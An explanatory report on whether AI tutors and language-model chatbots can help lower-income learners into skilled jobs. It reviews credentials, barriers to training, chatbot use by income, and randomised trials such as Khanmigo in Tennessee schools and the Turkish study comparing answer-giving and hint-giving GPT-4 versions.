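# Can AI tutoring and self-study with language models help lower-income learners into skilled jobs?

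## The steps between a lower-income learner and a skilled job

AI tutoring uses software to do part of a human tutor's work, such as setting practice, giving hints and responding to mistakes. Schools have had such software for decades. Since late 2022, large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have made passable explanations of almost any subject available on any phone. ChatGPT now has over 900 million weekly users, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Almost half of its messages come from people of college age, and over a quarter of what they send is about learning.

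Language models have revived an old hope that people with little money and few formal qualifications could learn skilled work at home, for almost nothing, and then get a job doing it. In this report, a lower-income learner is someone from a household with little money, though studies often use a substitute measure, such as having no degree or living in a poor country. Several steps lie between starting to learn and getting a skilled job, and researchers have mostly studied them one at a time.

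### Tutors, chatbots and older tutoring programs

Intelligent tutoring systems came before tutors based on language models. They keep a running estimate of how well a learner has mastered each skill and use it to choose the next task and hint. A pupil who keeps getting fractions wrong gets more fraction problems, perhaps with a worked example, before moving on to equations. These systems do not need a language model, and they can teach only the subjects built into them.

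The term "AI tutor" covers any software designed to teach, whether it runs on an older adaptive system or on a language model. The most prominent tutor built on a language model is probably Khanmigo, from the education provider Khan Academy. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) reports that there were still very few extensive evaluations of such systems as of early 2026.

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, will give a full answer when asked for one, which is useful at work but less suited to learning. It is still the obvious tool for self-study, where learners decide what to study, when and for how long, because it is free or cheap and covers almost any subject. A chatbot and a tutor can also run on the same model. In a Turkish high-school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes review, both versions used GPT-4, but only one was instructed to withhold direct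 answers. So a good result from a tutor that a research team tuned to one maths course is weak evidence of what someone learning bookkeeping will get from the free version of ChatGPT.

### Skilled jobs and credentials

A skilled job here means work that normally requires training or a credential beyond secondary school. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts occupations by the education that entrants typically need, and its *Occupations that Need More Education for Entry are Projected to Grow Faster* (2025) places about 41% of the 170 million US jobs in 2024 in categories above a high school diploma. Most of these are bachelor's-level jobs, which make up a quarter of all employment and have median pay of $92,260. Jobs that require a shorter award after high school, such as a certificate, make up 6.2% of the total and pay $48,980, only slightly more than the $47,150 for jobs that require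 just a high school diploma. Since skilled jobs are not always well paid, a learner with little to spend has good reason to check the pay for the jobs a course leads to.

The 41% figure is rough. BLS's *Measures of education and training* explains that each occupation gets one typical path even where several exist, so registered nurses count as bachelor's-level although some enter with an associate's degree or a diploma. Apprenticeship is recorded separately, under on-the-job training, so the 41% leaves out trades that take people straight from high school into a long apprenticeship, even though they fit the definition above. The category between high school and a bachelor's degree is also broad, covering 106 of more than 800 occupations in BLS's *Projected job openings in occupations typically requiring some postsecondary education, 2024–34* (2026). Heavy truck driving has the most projected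 openings of these, at 237,600 a year, and a chatbot can help learners study for the theory test but can't teach them to reverse the truck.

Four kinds of credential matter for getting into skilled jobs, and two of them have easily confused names. The counts in the table come from Credential Engine's *Counting Credentials 2025* (2025), a census of the credentials American providers offer.

| Credential | Who awards it | What the holder has done | Number on offer in the US |
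|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | College or university | Completed a programme of study | 264,099 |
| Licence | Government, usually a state board | Met legal requirements for education, training and tests | 14,331 |
| Certification | Industry or professional body | Passed a test; usually has to renew | 6,892 |
| Certificate | College, bootcamp, online platform or employer | Completed a course or programme, perhaps with no supervised exam | 486,352 |

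A licence is permission to work in an occupation, so a self-taught nurse cannot practise without one, however skilled. A certification, such as CompTIA A+ for IT support, is evidence of skill that an employer may or may not value. Certificates vary most, because outside academic settings there is no standard for the length or difficulty of the training. Credential Engine counts 339,405 certificates that only show that someone completed a single course, 78% more than in 2022.

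How much a licence or certification matters depends on the field. According to BLS's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 71% of healthcare practitioners and technicians hold a licence, while 87% of people in computing and mathematical work hold neither a licence nor a certification.

Where the law does not require a credential, it works as a signal that employers take as evidence of ability they can't observe directly. Brookings' *The credential boom is here, but which ones actually help workers?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 156.5 million US résumés, in which a first non-degree credential relevant to the job was associated with 6.8% higher pay for workers without a bachelor's degree. Résumé data can't establish whether the credential caused the difference, since people who finish courses might have earned more anyway.

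### The barriers, and which of them a tutor could lower

A lower-income adult who wants a skilled job tends to face several obstacles at once: tuition, lost wages, lack of time, weak basic skills, no credential and no contacts in the field. An AI tutor could plausibly reduce tuition and help with weak basic skills, but it does much less about the other obstacles.

Tuition is the smaller part of what a degree costs. *Is College Still Worth It?* (2025), by New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics, estimates that the average student pays about $30,000 in direct costs over four years, after grants and tax benefits. The student also gives up the $150,000 in wages that a typical high school graduate would have earned in that time. A free tutor that replaced all college teaching would therefore remove about a sixth of the $180,000 total, but the student would not get a degree. It could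 reduce the lost wages only by letting people study around a job, which would take up their evenings.

Lack of time keeps many adults from training. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked adults aged 25 to 65 for the main reason they could not take training they wanted. *Helping adults overcome barriers to training* reports that 29% named work commitments, 18% family responsibilities, 13% cost, and 9% an inconvenient time or place. An AI tutor helps with the last problem because learners can use it at midnight and without paying bus fare, but it does not give them more free time. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026) describes workers in US cities who want to study AI but cannot, because getting through the day takes everything they have. Others finish online courses and bootcamps but end up in short-term, low-wage work.

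Weak basic skills keep people out of education and training at an earlier step. OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 26% of adults with low literacy take part in learning, compared with about 40% of all adults. The gap by education is wider. In EU figures for 2024 cited by the OECD, 5.5% of adults without upper-secondary schooling had been in education or training over the previous four weeks, compared with 21.6% of adults with a tertiary degree. An AI tutor could help people with weak basic skills by explaining a topic such as percentages as many times as they need. But most of these tools rely on reading and typing, so the weakest readers may benefit least.

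A tutor can prepare someone for an exam, but credentials and professional contacts usually have to come from somebody else. Work Shift's *The State of play* describes a student who got a job at Bloomberg through Basta, a nonprofit that helps first-generation students build professional networks. Basta pairs its AI tools with human coaches, so we can't tell from one success story how much each contributed.

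### The chain from tool to job

A lower-income learner's path to a skilled job has five steps: take-up (getting the tool and using it), learning, proof of skill, hiring, and the availability of skilled jobs. Lowering a barrier helps with only one of these steps. The overall chance of reaching a skilled job is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a city offers 100 lower-income adults a free AI tutor for an IT certification. Fifty of them use it. Of those 50, 20 pass the exam who would otherwise have missed it. Of those 20, 5 get a job because of the certification. The offer has produced 5 jobs per 100 people:

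50/100 × 20/50 × 5/20 = 5/100

None of the three fractions looks very low, yet 95 of the 100 people who received the offer have no new job. The middle fraction depends on both learning the skill and proving it. The last depends on both employers' choices and the number of openings.

A much better tutor that doubled the number of extra passes to 40 would lead to 10 jobs, but only 2 if just 10 people used it. If employers cut back on junior IT staff and hired 2 of the original 20 instead of 5, there would be only 2 jobs even though the teaching hadn't changed. Where an occupation requires a licence that requires a degree, tutoring alone would lead to no jobs, because learners without the degree couldn't be hired.

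The phrases "would otherwise have missed" and "because of" exclude people who would have succeeded without the tool. If 30 users passed but 10 of them would have passed with a library book, only 20 count. The fractions may also change as more people use the tool. The first 50 users are probably the keenest, so a campaign that persuaded the other 50 to use it would be unlikely to yield another 5 jobs. The calculation also doesn't show whether the five took jobs that other applicants would have filled. If they did, the learners gained without raising the city's total employment.

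### Reading the trials

A randomised trial is designed to show what would have happened without a tool. Researchers assign people by chance to get the tool or not, so the two groups start out alike on average and later differences can be attributed to the tool.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered a tool, counting people who ignore the offer. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly chose who could use AI. About 70% of those allowed to use it did. The share of text that detection software flagged as machine-written was 22.2 percentage points higher in the essays of the group with access, non-users included, which is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the share who used AI gives the effect on users, 31.8 points, assuming that permission alone changed nothing for those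 who ignored it. In the invented example, the tutor leads to 5 more jobs per 100 people offered it and 10 more per 100 users. The city paying for 100 accounts should look at the figure per 100 people offered the tutor, although the company selling it will quote the figure per 100 users.

Effects on jobs are also hard to detect. If 40% of the comparison group would find skilled work without help and the tutor raised that to 45%, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials that measure test scores need far fewer people and produce results within weeks, which partly explains why there are so many of them.

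Researchers compare gains across tests with different scales by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI scored 7.2 points (0.28 SD) higher on a test they took without it, so one SD on this test is about 26 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. IES, the research arm of the US Education Department, uses the same conversion and equates 0.4 SD with 16 percentile points.

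A gain of 0.3 SD is large for education. Contractor and Reyes report a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of education programmes, and an average of 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring. Human tutoring is the usual benchmark for AI tutors because one-to-one teaching is the gold standard, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

Much larger estimates deserve suspicion. Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, pooled 52 studies of generative AI in teaching and found an average effect of 1.19 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 88th. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. When they extrapolated to a study of unlimited size, the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero.

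### Who the studies sample

This research includes few poor adults looking for work. Of the 52 studies that Tang and colleagues pooled, 34 took place in higher education, 11 in secondary schools and 7 in primary schools. Contractor and Reyes list 14 randomised trials that later tested what people had learned without letting them use AI. All the samples consist of students, because they excluded trials on working professionals and general online participants. Some of the students lived in poor countries, including 759 secondary pupils in a trial in Nigeria and 1,423 in another in Sierra Leone. But these children had organised sessions with teachers, unlike an adult studying alone after a shift.

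The closest thing to an exception uses education as a stand-in for income. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Without it, the more educated group outscored the less educated by 0.548 SD. With it, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.139 SD. The result is about doing a task with help, not training for an occupation or getting hired, and education still affected how well people performed once the assistant was gone.

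There is little research on job seekers themselves. *Bridging Skills and Employment*, a review of digital-skills training, found limited evidence that such programmes work and a particular shortage of rigorous evaluations. In autumn 2026, the American Institutes for Research (AIR) was still inviting organisations to propose projects to build evidence on how AI can help workers (*We Want to Hear from You*). AIR's own study with the technology training provider Per Scholas, outlined in *Accelerating Careers Through AI* (2026), does follow learners into employment. But it tests a résumé coach, an interview coach and a skills-matching assessment, so it bears on hiring more than on learning. The final report is due in summer 2028.

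## Who can get an AI tutor, and who keeps using it

Anyone with a phone and a data connection can now get some AI tutoring for free. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both have free versions. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that works through a problem by asking guiding questions, and free users got it from the start. Khan Academy doesn't charge for its lessons and practice exercises. The free versions of the chatbots mainly restrict heavy use of the stronger models, and removing most of those limits usually costs $20 a month.

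A $20 AI subscription costs nearly three hours' pay before tax for someone on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and less than one hour's at the median pay for jobs that require just a high school diploma. But Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports that about 2% of US households have a generative AI subscription, based on PNC Bank's card data, and that they keep it for seven months on average. Card data would miss subscriptions that employers buy for their staff. Even so, most chatbot users, rich or poor, must be using free versions, so the subscription price can't explain much of the difference in use between rich and poor.

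The device probably matters more. In early 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 41% of adults in households earning under $30,000 had no desktop or laptop computer. That figure is old, but the problem remains. A phone is fine for asking why a bookkeeper records every transaction twice, but it is poor for practising spreadsheets, and an IT trainee can't use it to practise installing and breaking an operating system.

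### Chatbot use by income and education

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. Lower income here means a family income below about $51,900 for a household of three. Age probably explains some of the gap, since only 23% of people over 65 use chatbots and many retired people have low incomes.

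*How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) breaks down AI use by education and employment, using a June 2025 Census Bureau survey that asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. The share answering yes was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school, 46.1% among those with a high school diploma and 55.8% among those with some college. It was 66.7% among employed people and 44.1% among unemployed people, who might have the most use for a free way to retrain.

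It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Overall use is rising, with 44% of adults in the Pew survey using ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. The Census figures range from 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7% of those above $150,000, but they can't be combined with Pew's to show a trend because the two surveys asked different questions and used different income brackets.

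Many people who don't use chatbots may not start. About six in ten of them told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using one, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how as a major reason. Roughly seven in ten said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Only 17% of lower-income adults think AI will affect them positively over the next 20 years, half the share among upper-income adults.

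People in poorer households also use different chatbots. In surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in March and April 2026, people in households earning under $50,000 made up 17% of ChatGPT's weekly users, 6% of Claude's (from a sample of only 201 people) and 32% of Meta AI's. About 24% of US adults live in such households. Meta AI's figure may be higher because Meta puts its chatbot inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which people already use. If so, a tutor that needs its own account and website starts at a disadvantage with lower-income learners.

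These figures count any use of AI, not just studying. In the Census data, 35.1% of respondents used it to search for information, the most common purpose, and 11.7% used it for help with school projects. The best evidence on whether people with an AI tutor study with it comes from schools, where researchers can log every message.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended small-group remedial sessions for 25 to 40 minutes a day. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, and in 14 of the 18 schools they used other maths software at least some of the time. About two-thirds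 of the pupils qualified for free or reduced-price school meals, the usual measure of low income in American schools.

This setting was about as favourable as possible for an AI tutor. The software was free to the pupils, who had time to use it during the school day with an adult in the room, and the tutor was one click away from the exercise. Practice on Khan Academy rose to about 30 minutes a week, compared with almost none in the other grades.

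Pupils did not talk to the tutor much, however. For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers could match each message to the exercise the pupil was doing. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Across the whole trial, pupils averaged 1.7 chats a week and typically sent about four messages per chat, or around seven messages a week, many of them a single word or number.

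Khan Academy set Khanmigo to withhold answers, because pupils with an unrestricted chatbot can end up doing worse in exams without it. Pupils responded to its hints and questions in ways that a teacher would recognise:

| What the pupil sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
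| A question about the maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest category is ambiguous, because a tutor that teaches by asking questions will get a lot of short answers, and a bare "48" may mean that the pupil is cooperating. But even if these short answers do show cooperation, most of the exchanges involved very little of the explaining and questioning that makes one-to-one tutoring work.

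Most pupils seem never to have asked Khanmigo for much. In the logs, demands for the answer are only part of a category that makes up an eighth of messages. Among pupils still attending the sessions, chats held steady at about 2.6 a week through the second year, even as practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes. The logs fit this explanation better than the one in Barshay (2026), *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, which reports that many pupils tried to extract the answer and largely stopped using the tutor when it wouldn't give one.

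Giving a grade Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference could be chance. Oreopoulos and Low estimate the gain at 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms, so ordinary practice could account for the whole gain. Khanmigo may still have contributed, but the trial had no group using Khan Academy alone to test this.

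### Sal Khan's reply

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, agrees that pupils hardly used the tutor but disputes the trial's headline number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers 0.14 SD, which he describes as the gain for pupils with sustained access. Pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores rose far enough, and about 40% of the sample had left by the final term, but the researchers kept counting them. Khan argues that including these pupils in the average understates the programme's effect on those who were still getting it.

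He is right about that, but he misdescribes how the researchers got the number. He writes that they isolated the pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. In fact they took the effect on all pupils in the chosen grades and divided it by the share of time those pupils were still attending:

0.084 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.14

The same division turns the effect of being offered a tool into the effect on people who use it. It is valid only if the sessions did nothing for pupils' scores in the terms after they left. If pupils kept some of the benefit, the division overstates the effect on those still attending, which is why Oreopoulos and Low treat 0.14 as an upper bound. Khan suggests the figure could have been higher still if the fastest improvers had stayed. That may be true, but it is a guess, because the schools didn't run a programme in which they stayed.

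Comparing only the pupils who stayed in the sessions would have given a worse answer. If the software works, it pushes more of its pupils over the threshold and out of the sessions, so those who remain are disproportionately pupils it didn't help, while the comparison grades lose fewer of their improving pupils. The researchers saw signs of this. Among pupils still attending, the Khan Academy group had started each term 0.09 SD behind the comparison group, but there was no clear gap in the full sample.

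Here the bias would have made Khan Academy look less effective. In studies of optional software, it usually makes the program look more effective, because keener pupils tend to keep using it. Comparing heavy users with everyone else therefore can't separate the program's effect from whatever made those pupils keep using it. Random assignment solves this only if researchers compare everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the program.

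The 0.14 also reflects the whole package of practice, scheduling and tutor, so it isn't evidence that Khanmigo in particular helped. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan concedes that the first version did not change learning as much as many had hoped.

### Minutes a week on a reading platform

Unlike the Tennessee pupils, who practised but ignored the tutor, younger children in two other school districts barely opened theirs. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials with an AI reading platform. All 355 children, more than 80% from disadvantaged homes, had the platform and were supposed to use it in at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some worked alone. Others worked in groups of two to five with a human helper, whose job was to encourage them, fix technical problems and talk about how it was going, but not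 to teach reading. In District A the helpers were staff at an after-school programme, and in District B they were middle school pupils who were doing well in English.

Of the children working alone, 39% in District A and 47% in District B never used the platform. The whole group averaged about two minutes of use a week in District A and five in District B. The platform's provider says benefits typically begin at around 30 minutes a week.

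The helpers made a difference to use. Children who had one spent more time on the platform, even though the helper's check-ins took up about half of each session, and they read 71% more stories a week in District A and 80% more in District B. The percentages sound impressive because the starting point was so low. Over a 36-week school year, the weekly averages add up to this:

| Group | Minutes a week | Hours in a 36-week year |
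|---|---|---|
| District A, alone | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| District A, with helper | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| District B, alone | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| District B, with helper | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Provider's threshold for benefits | 30 | 18 |

The actual totals were smaller because the programmes ran for only 14 to 31 weeks. Robinson and colleagues calculate that over the whole trial the helper added about 22 minutes of reading practice in District A and 98 in District B. Reading scores didn't improve in either district. The estimated effects were slightly negative, but chance could easily explain them.

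Because every child in these trials had the platform, we can't tell from the result whether it teaches reading to those who use it. The result does show how far typical use can fall below what the seller intends. Even at District B's better rate, an adult would study for less than six hours in 36 weeks, while an evening class that meets for three hours a week would provide 108 hours.

The Tennessee pupils logged much more time, averaging 10.8 hours in the second year. At the gain per hour that Oreopoulos and Low estimate, pupils would need about 42 hours to gain 0.3 SD, roughly what good human tutoring delivers. That assumes later hours help as much as the first, which nobody has tested there.

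### Free online courses

Adults had a similar experience with online courses a decade ago. From 2012, universities including Harvard and MIT put whole courses online for anyone to take. Supporters hoped these massive open online courses, or MOOCs, would bring a top education to people who could not afford one. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3% of people who joined Harvard and MIT's online courses in 2017–18 completed them, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a verified certificate.

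The 3% completion rate is a harsh measure, because many people sign up to look around and don't intend to finish. The gap between 3% and 46% also doesn't show that charging people makes them study, because those who paid had already decided they wanted the certificate.

Differences by social background are harder to explain away. In *Democratizing Education?* (2015), John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 of these courses and found that American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average resident. Among those who registered, the better-off were also more likely to earn a certificate. The differences were larger for teenagers and young adults, whose careers a free course might have changed the most.

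The comparison with MOOCs may be unfair to AI tutors, because a chatbot will explain a point again at any hour, while a MOOC learner who got stuck had little more than a forum. That should help a good deal if people dropped out because they were stuck. But the Tennessee pupils had this kind of help when they got stuck and mostly didn't ask for it. People also drop out because they are tired or busy, or because the reward is a long way off, and better explanations do little about these problems.

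### Why optional help reaches people who already study well

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes what education researchers call the "five-percent problem", the rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use educational software as its makers recommend. In a recent Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI reading tutor, users outperformed similar children who didn't use it, and the company's chief executive points to a long record of positive studies. But *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that only 249 of 8,036 children at risk of falling behind, or about 3%, met the recommended usage.

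The 5% differ systematically from other pupils. In the reading trials, the children who used the platform on their own were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education. Oreopoulos and Low cite research finding that advantaged families are the most likely to use optional educational resources, and that weaker pupils gain less from each hour on Khan Academy.

Part of the reason is that asking for help is a skill. A learner has to notice that something doesn't make sense and turn that confusion into a question. Strong students do this out of habit, but weak students may not notice what they don't understand, and may have learned to hide it. Asking also takes effort now, while any benefit comes weeks or months later, and correcting one wrong answer never seems to matter much. A tutor that waits for questions will therefore be used mostly by people who were already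 good at asking them.

This selection can also inflate study results. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram notes that the pupils in a Taiwanese trial of a chatbot for learning programming had all volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their college applications, and many had highly educated parents. Their results are a poor guide to what would happen if a city gave accounts to everyone on its unemployment rolls.

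Adults retraining for work have a stronger motive than a 12-year-old in remedial maths, which should help, but they have no timetable and no teacher in the room. Motivation alone is not enough, since some learners at the job-training provider Per Scholas never opened the tutoring system they had.

### What gets people to keep using it

The median American Khan Academy user logs only a few hours a year. Setting aside time seems to help only if somebody makes sure the work gets done. It worked for practice in Tennessee, but the children in the reading trials also had time set aside and hardly used it.

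The strongest evidence that a supervisor helps comes from a randomised trial in India, led by Oreopoulos, of about 5,500 pupils in 74 schools. One group had Khan Academy alone, and the other also had a computer lab supervisor who made sure pupils used it for about an hour a week. Pupils with the supervisor scored 0.44 to 0.47 SD higher at the end of the year, according to Khan Academy's own summary of the trial. That is a very large effect, and more than extra practice would predict, since 36 hours at the Tennessee rate would give about 0.26 SD. The supervisors may have done more than make sure pupils put in the hours, or pupils in these schools may have had more to gain from each hour.

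Results have been less consistent when programmes work through the regular teacher. The poverty research network J-PAL reports on two randomised trials in large US school districts that coached teachers to fit this kind of software into their maths lessons. Scores improved in one trial, and results were mixed in the other.

Another approach is to let teachers assign the tutor as ordinary coursework. Teachers at schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, did this with an AI maths tutor called Goblins, choosing which problems each pupil got. Pupils could speak to it, in Spanish if they liked, and it answered through a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, compared with the usual 5%, and that those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who did less. Pupils were not randomly assigned to Goblins, so the score difference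 may only reflect who was willing to practise. Two problems a week is also a low bar, and only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week or more.

Khan Academy has tried to make its tutor harder to ignore. In January 2026, partway through the trial's second year, it set Khanmigo's chat window to open by default. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. The company has since rebuilt the product so that Khanmigo steps in after a wrong answer, and Khan plans to let corrections made with its help count towards finishing an exercise. The trial ended before these later changes, so it did not test them.

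A follow-up experiment in the same Tennessee district offers some early support for the idea. According to the education news site Chalkbeat, Oreopoulos and colleagues built their own maths program in which the AI appeared without pupils asking for it, and pupils could not move on until they had the right answer. They worked more slowly and got more problems right. A week later, without the AI, they did slightly better than a comparison group, although the researchers describe that effect as small and imprecise. Adults studying at home, however, can quit the program at any time.

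Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University, a pioneer of intelligent tutoring systems, is combining tutoring software with human tutors. His software detects when pupils are losing focus and alerts a remote tutor, who tries to get them working again. Koedinger told a reporter that this was having more success, but gave no figures. It would suit adult learners better than most of these remedies, because they wouldn't all need to be in the same room at the same time and one tutor could monitor many people studying at odd hours. But so far, nearly all the trials of ways to keep people using these tools have been with schoolchildren.

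## How help from a language model builds or replaces a learner's skill

A learner who uses an AI tool may still learn little from it, because a language model can either help them work out a problem or solve it for them. Either way, the learner ends up with a finished answer, so the difference shows up later, in what they can do without the AI. Supervised exams and practical tests at job interviews measure this unassisted performance.

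### One exchange with a tutor

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, reproduce a short session between an adult and a tutor built on Google's Gemini model. In the problem, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One of the x sides has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fence. The learner has to write an equation for the fencing, which should be 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

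The learner goes first and types x + 2y = 500. The equation is missing an entire side, but the tutor can't tell why from the equation alone. The learner may have forgotten that a rectangle has two x sides, or may think that a side with a gate in it doesn't count. So the tutor asks what the total would be if there were no gate, an easier question that will help in both cases.

The learner replies 2x + 2y = 500, which shows that they know a rectangle has two x sides. The tutor then asks about the gate, and the learner explains that the side with the gate isn't needed, so one x can be removed. This reveals the mistake, which is treating the gate as if it filled the whole side. The tutor asks whether the gate takes up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the learner writes the correct equation. The tutor asked three questions in all and wrote none of the equations.

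An intelligent tutoring system would then revise its estimate of what the learner knows. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and keeps a running probability that the learner has learned it. Suppose that probability is 40% for fences with gates. Suppose also that people who have the skill still slip up 10% of the time, and that people who lack it get the answer right by luck 20% of the time. If the learner solves the next gate problem, the estimate rises to 75%:

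(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

A wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 8%. After either a right or a wrong answer, the system raises the estimate slightly, because the learner may have learned something from the practice. Once the estimate passes a threshold such as 95%, the learner moves on.

Most tutors built on language models don't track what the learner knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that only 20 had an explicit model of the learner's knowledge, and only 14 used it to decide what the tutor did next. Conversation makes this knowledge harder to estimate, because a right answer after three hints is weaker evidence of skill than a right answer with none. Without an estimate, a tutor can handle each mistake well and still follow it with a problem that is much too easy or much too hard.

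### The same problem with a chatbot that gives the answer

Suppose the learner pastes the daycare problem into a general chatbot and asks for the answer. A current chatbot will return the right equation, probably with a clear explanation that the perimeter is 2x + 2y and the gate saves 10 feet, and the learner may understand all of it.

The learner has skipped most of the thinking, though, including picturing the yard, working out which sides need fencing, turning "a 10-foot gate" into "minus 10", and checking the equation against the description. The learner also never wrote x + 2y = 500, so nobody corrected the false idea that a gate cancels a whole side, and the learner will still hold it when an exam question has two gates. Reading an explanation gives practice in following a solution but not in producing one, which is a different skill.

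### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this difference, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths problems with their textbook and notes. Others used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4, and the rest used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solution. All the pupils then took an exam without help. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three grades, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

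| Group | Practice problems, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (gives answers) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (gives hints) | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The percentages are relative to the textbook group's average score, so a 17% loss would take a pupil from 60 marks to about 50.

Most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One of the researchers told the site that pupils tend to treat such tools as an "answer machine". Pupils copied the answers although they were right only 51% of the time.

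Some of the harm may have come from studying the chatbot's wrong solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, but the trial can't show how much of the 17% would remain with a chatbot that was always right. Better accuracy wouldn't stop pupils from copying, and they might copy more if they trusted the answers.

Pupils who used the hint-giving tutor did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice, but no better in the exam. The tutor would therefore have looked very successful if judged only by practice scores, which are the easiest results for a software company to collect. It was still better than the ordinary chatbot, by 0.18 SD on the exam in Contractor and Reyes's calculation, so its value depends on what a pupil would have used instead.

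A later study at a US university found the same gap between work done with help and work done without it. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, randomly gave about half of roughly 150 discrete maths students early access to a system with a chatbot that asked questions and gave partial hints, and a tool that commented on proofs students had already written. Students with early access did better on homework during that period, but not on the midterm exams.

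The chatbot was designed not to give away answers, and two people who checked 80 of its conversations found that it never did, although some students kept pressing for one. Students who used the chatbot more later scored lower on the third midterm, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and confidence. Use of the proof-review tool had no such link, possibly because students have to write something before it will respond. Another possible explanation is that the adjustments didn't fully account for struggling students using the chatbot more.

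### A tutor that steps in after each mistake

The dog daycare exchange comes from an experiment by Asher and colleagues with 400 American adults, whose average age was about 40. None of them could set up a simple equation of this kind at the start. They all attempted three practice problems, and the researchers randomly varied what happened after each attempt. Everyone then took an unaided test that included harder versions of the practice problems.

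| What followed each attempt | Minutes of practice | Helpfulness rating, out of 6 | Score on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct equation | 6.8 | 4.2 | 41% |
| The equation and a general explanation | 6.8 | 4.4 | 48% |
| The same, plus an AI explanation of the learner's own error | 7.3 | 4.8 | 42% |
| An AI tutor's questions, until the learner solved it or ran out of tries | 13.3 | 5.0 | 54% |

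People who used the tutor scored 0.24 SD higher than those who read explanations. With its help they corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. They also found the session less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. The researchers had predicted that the tutor would take longer and teach no more, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result in its favor.

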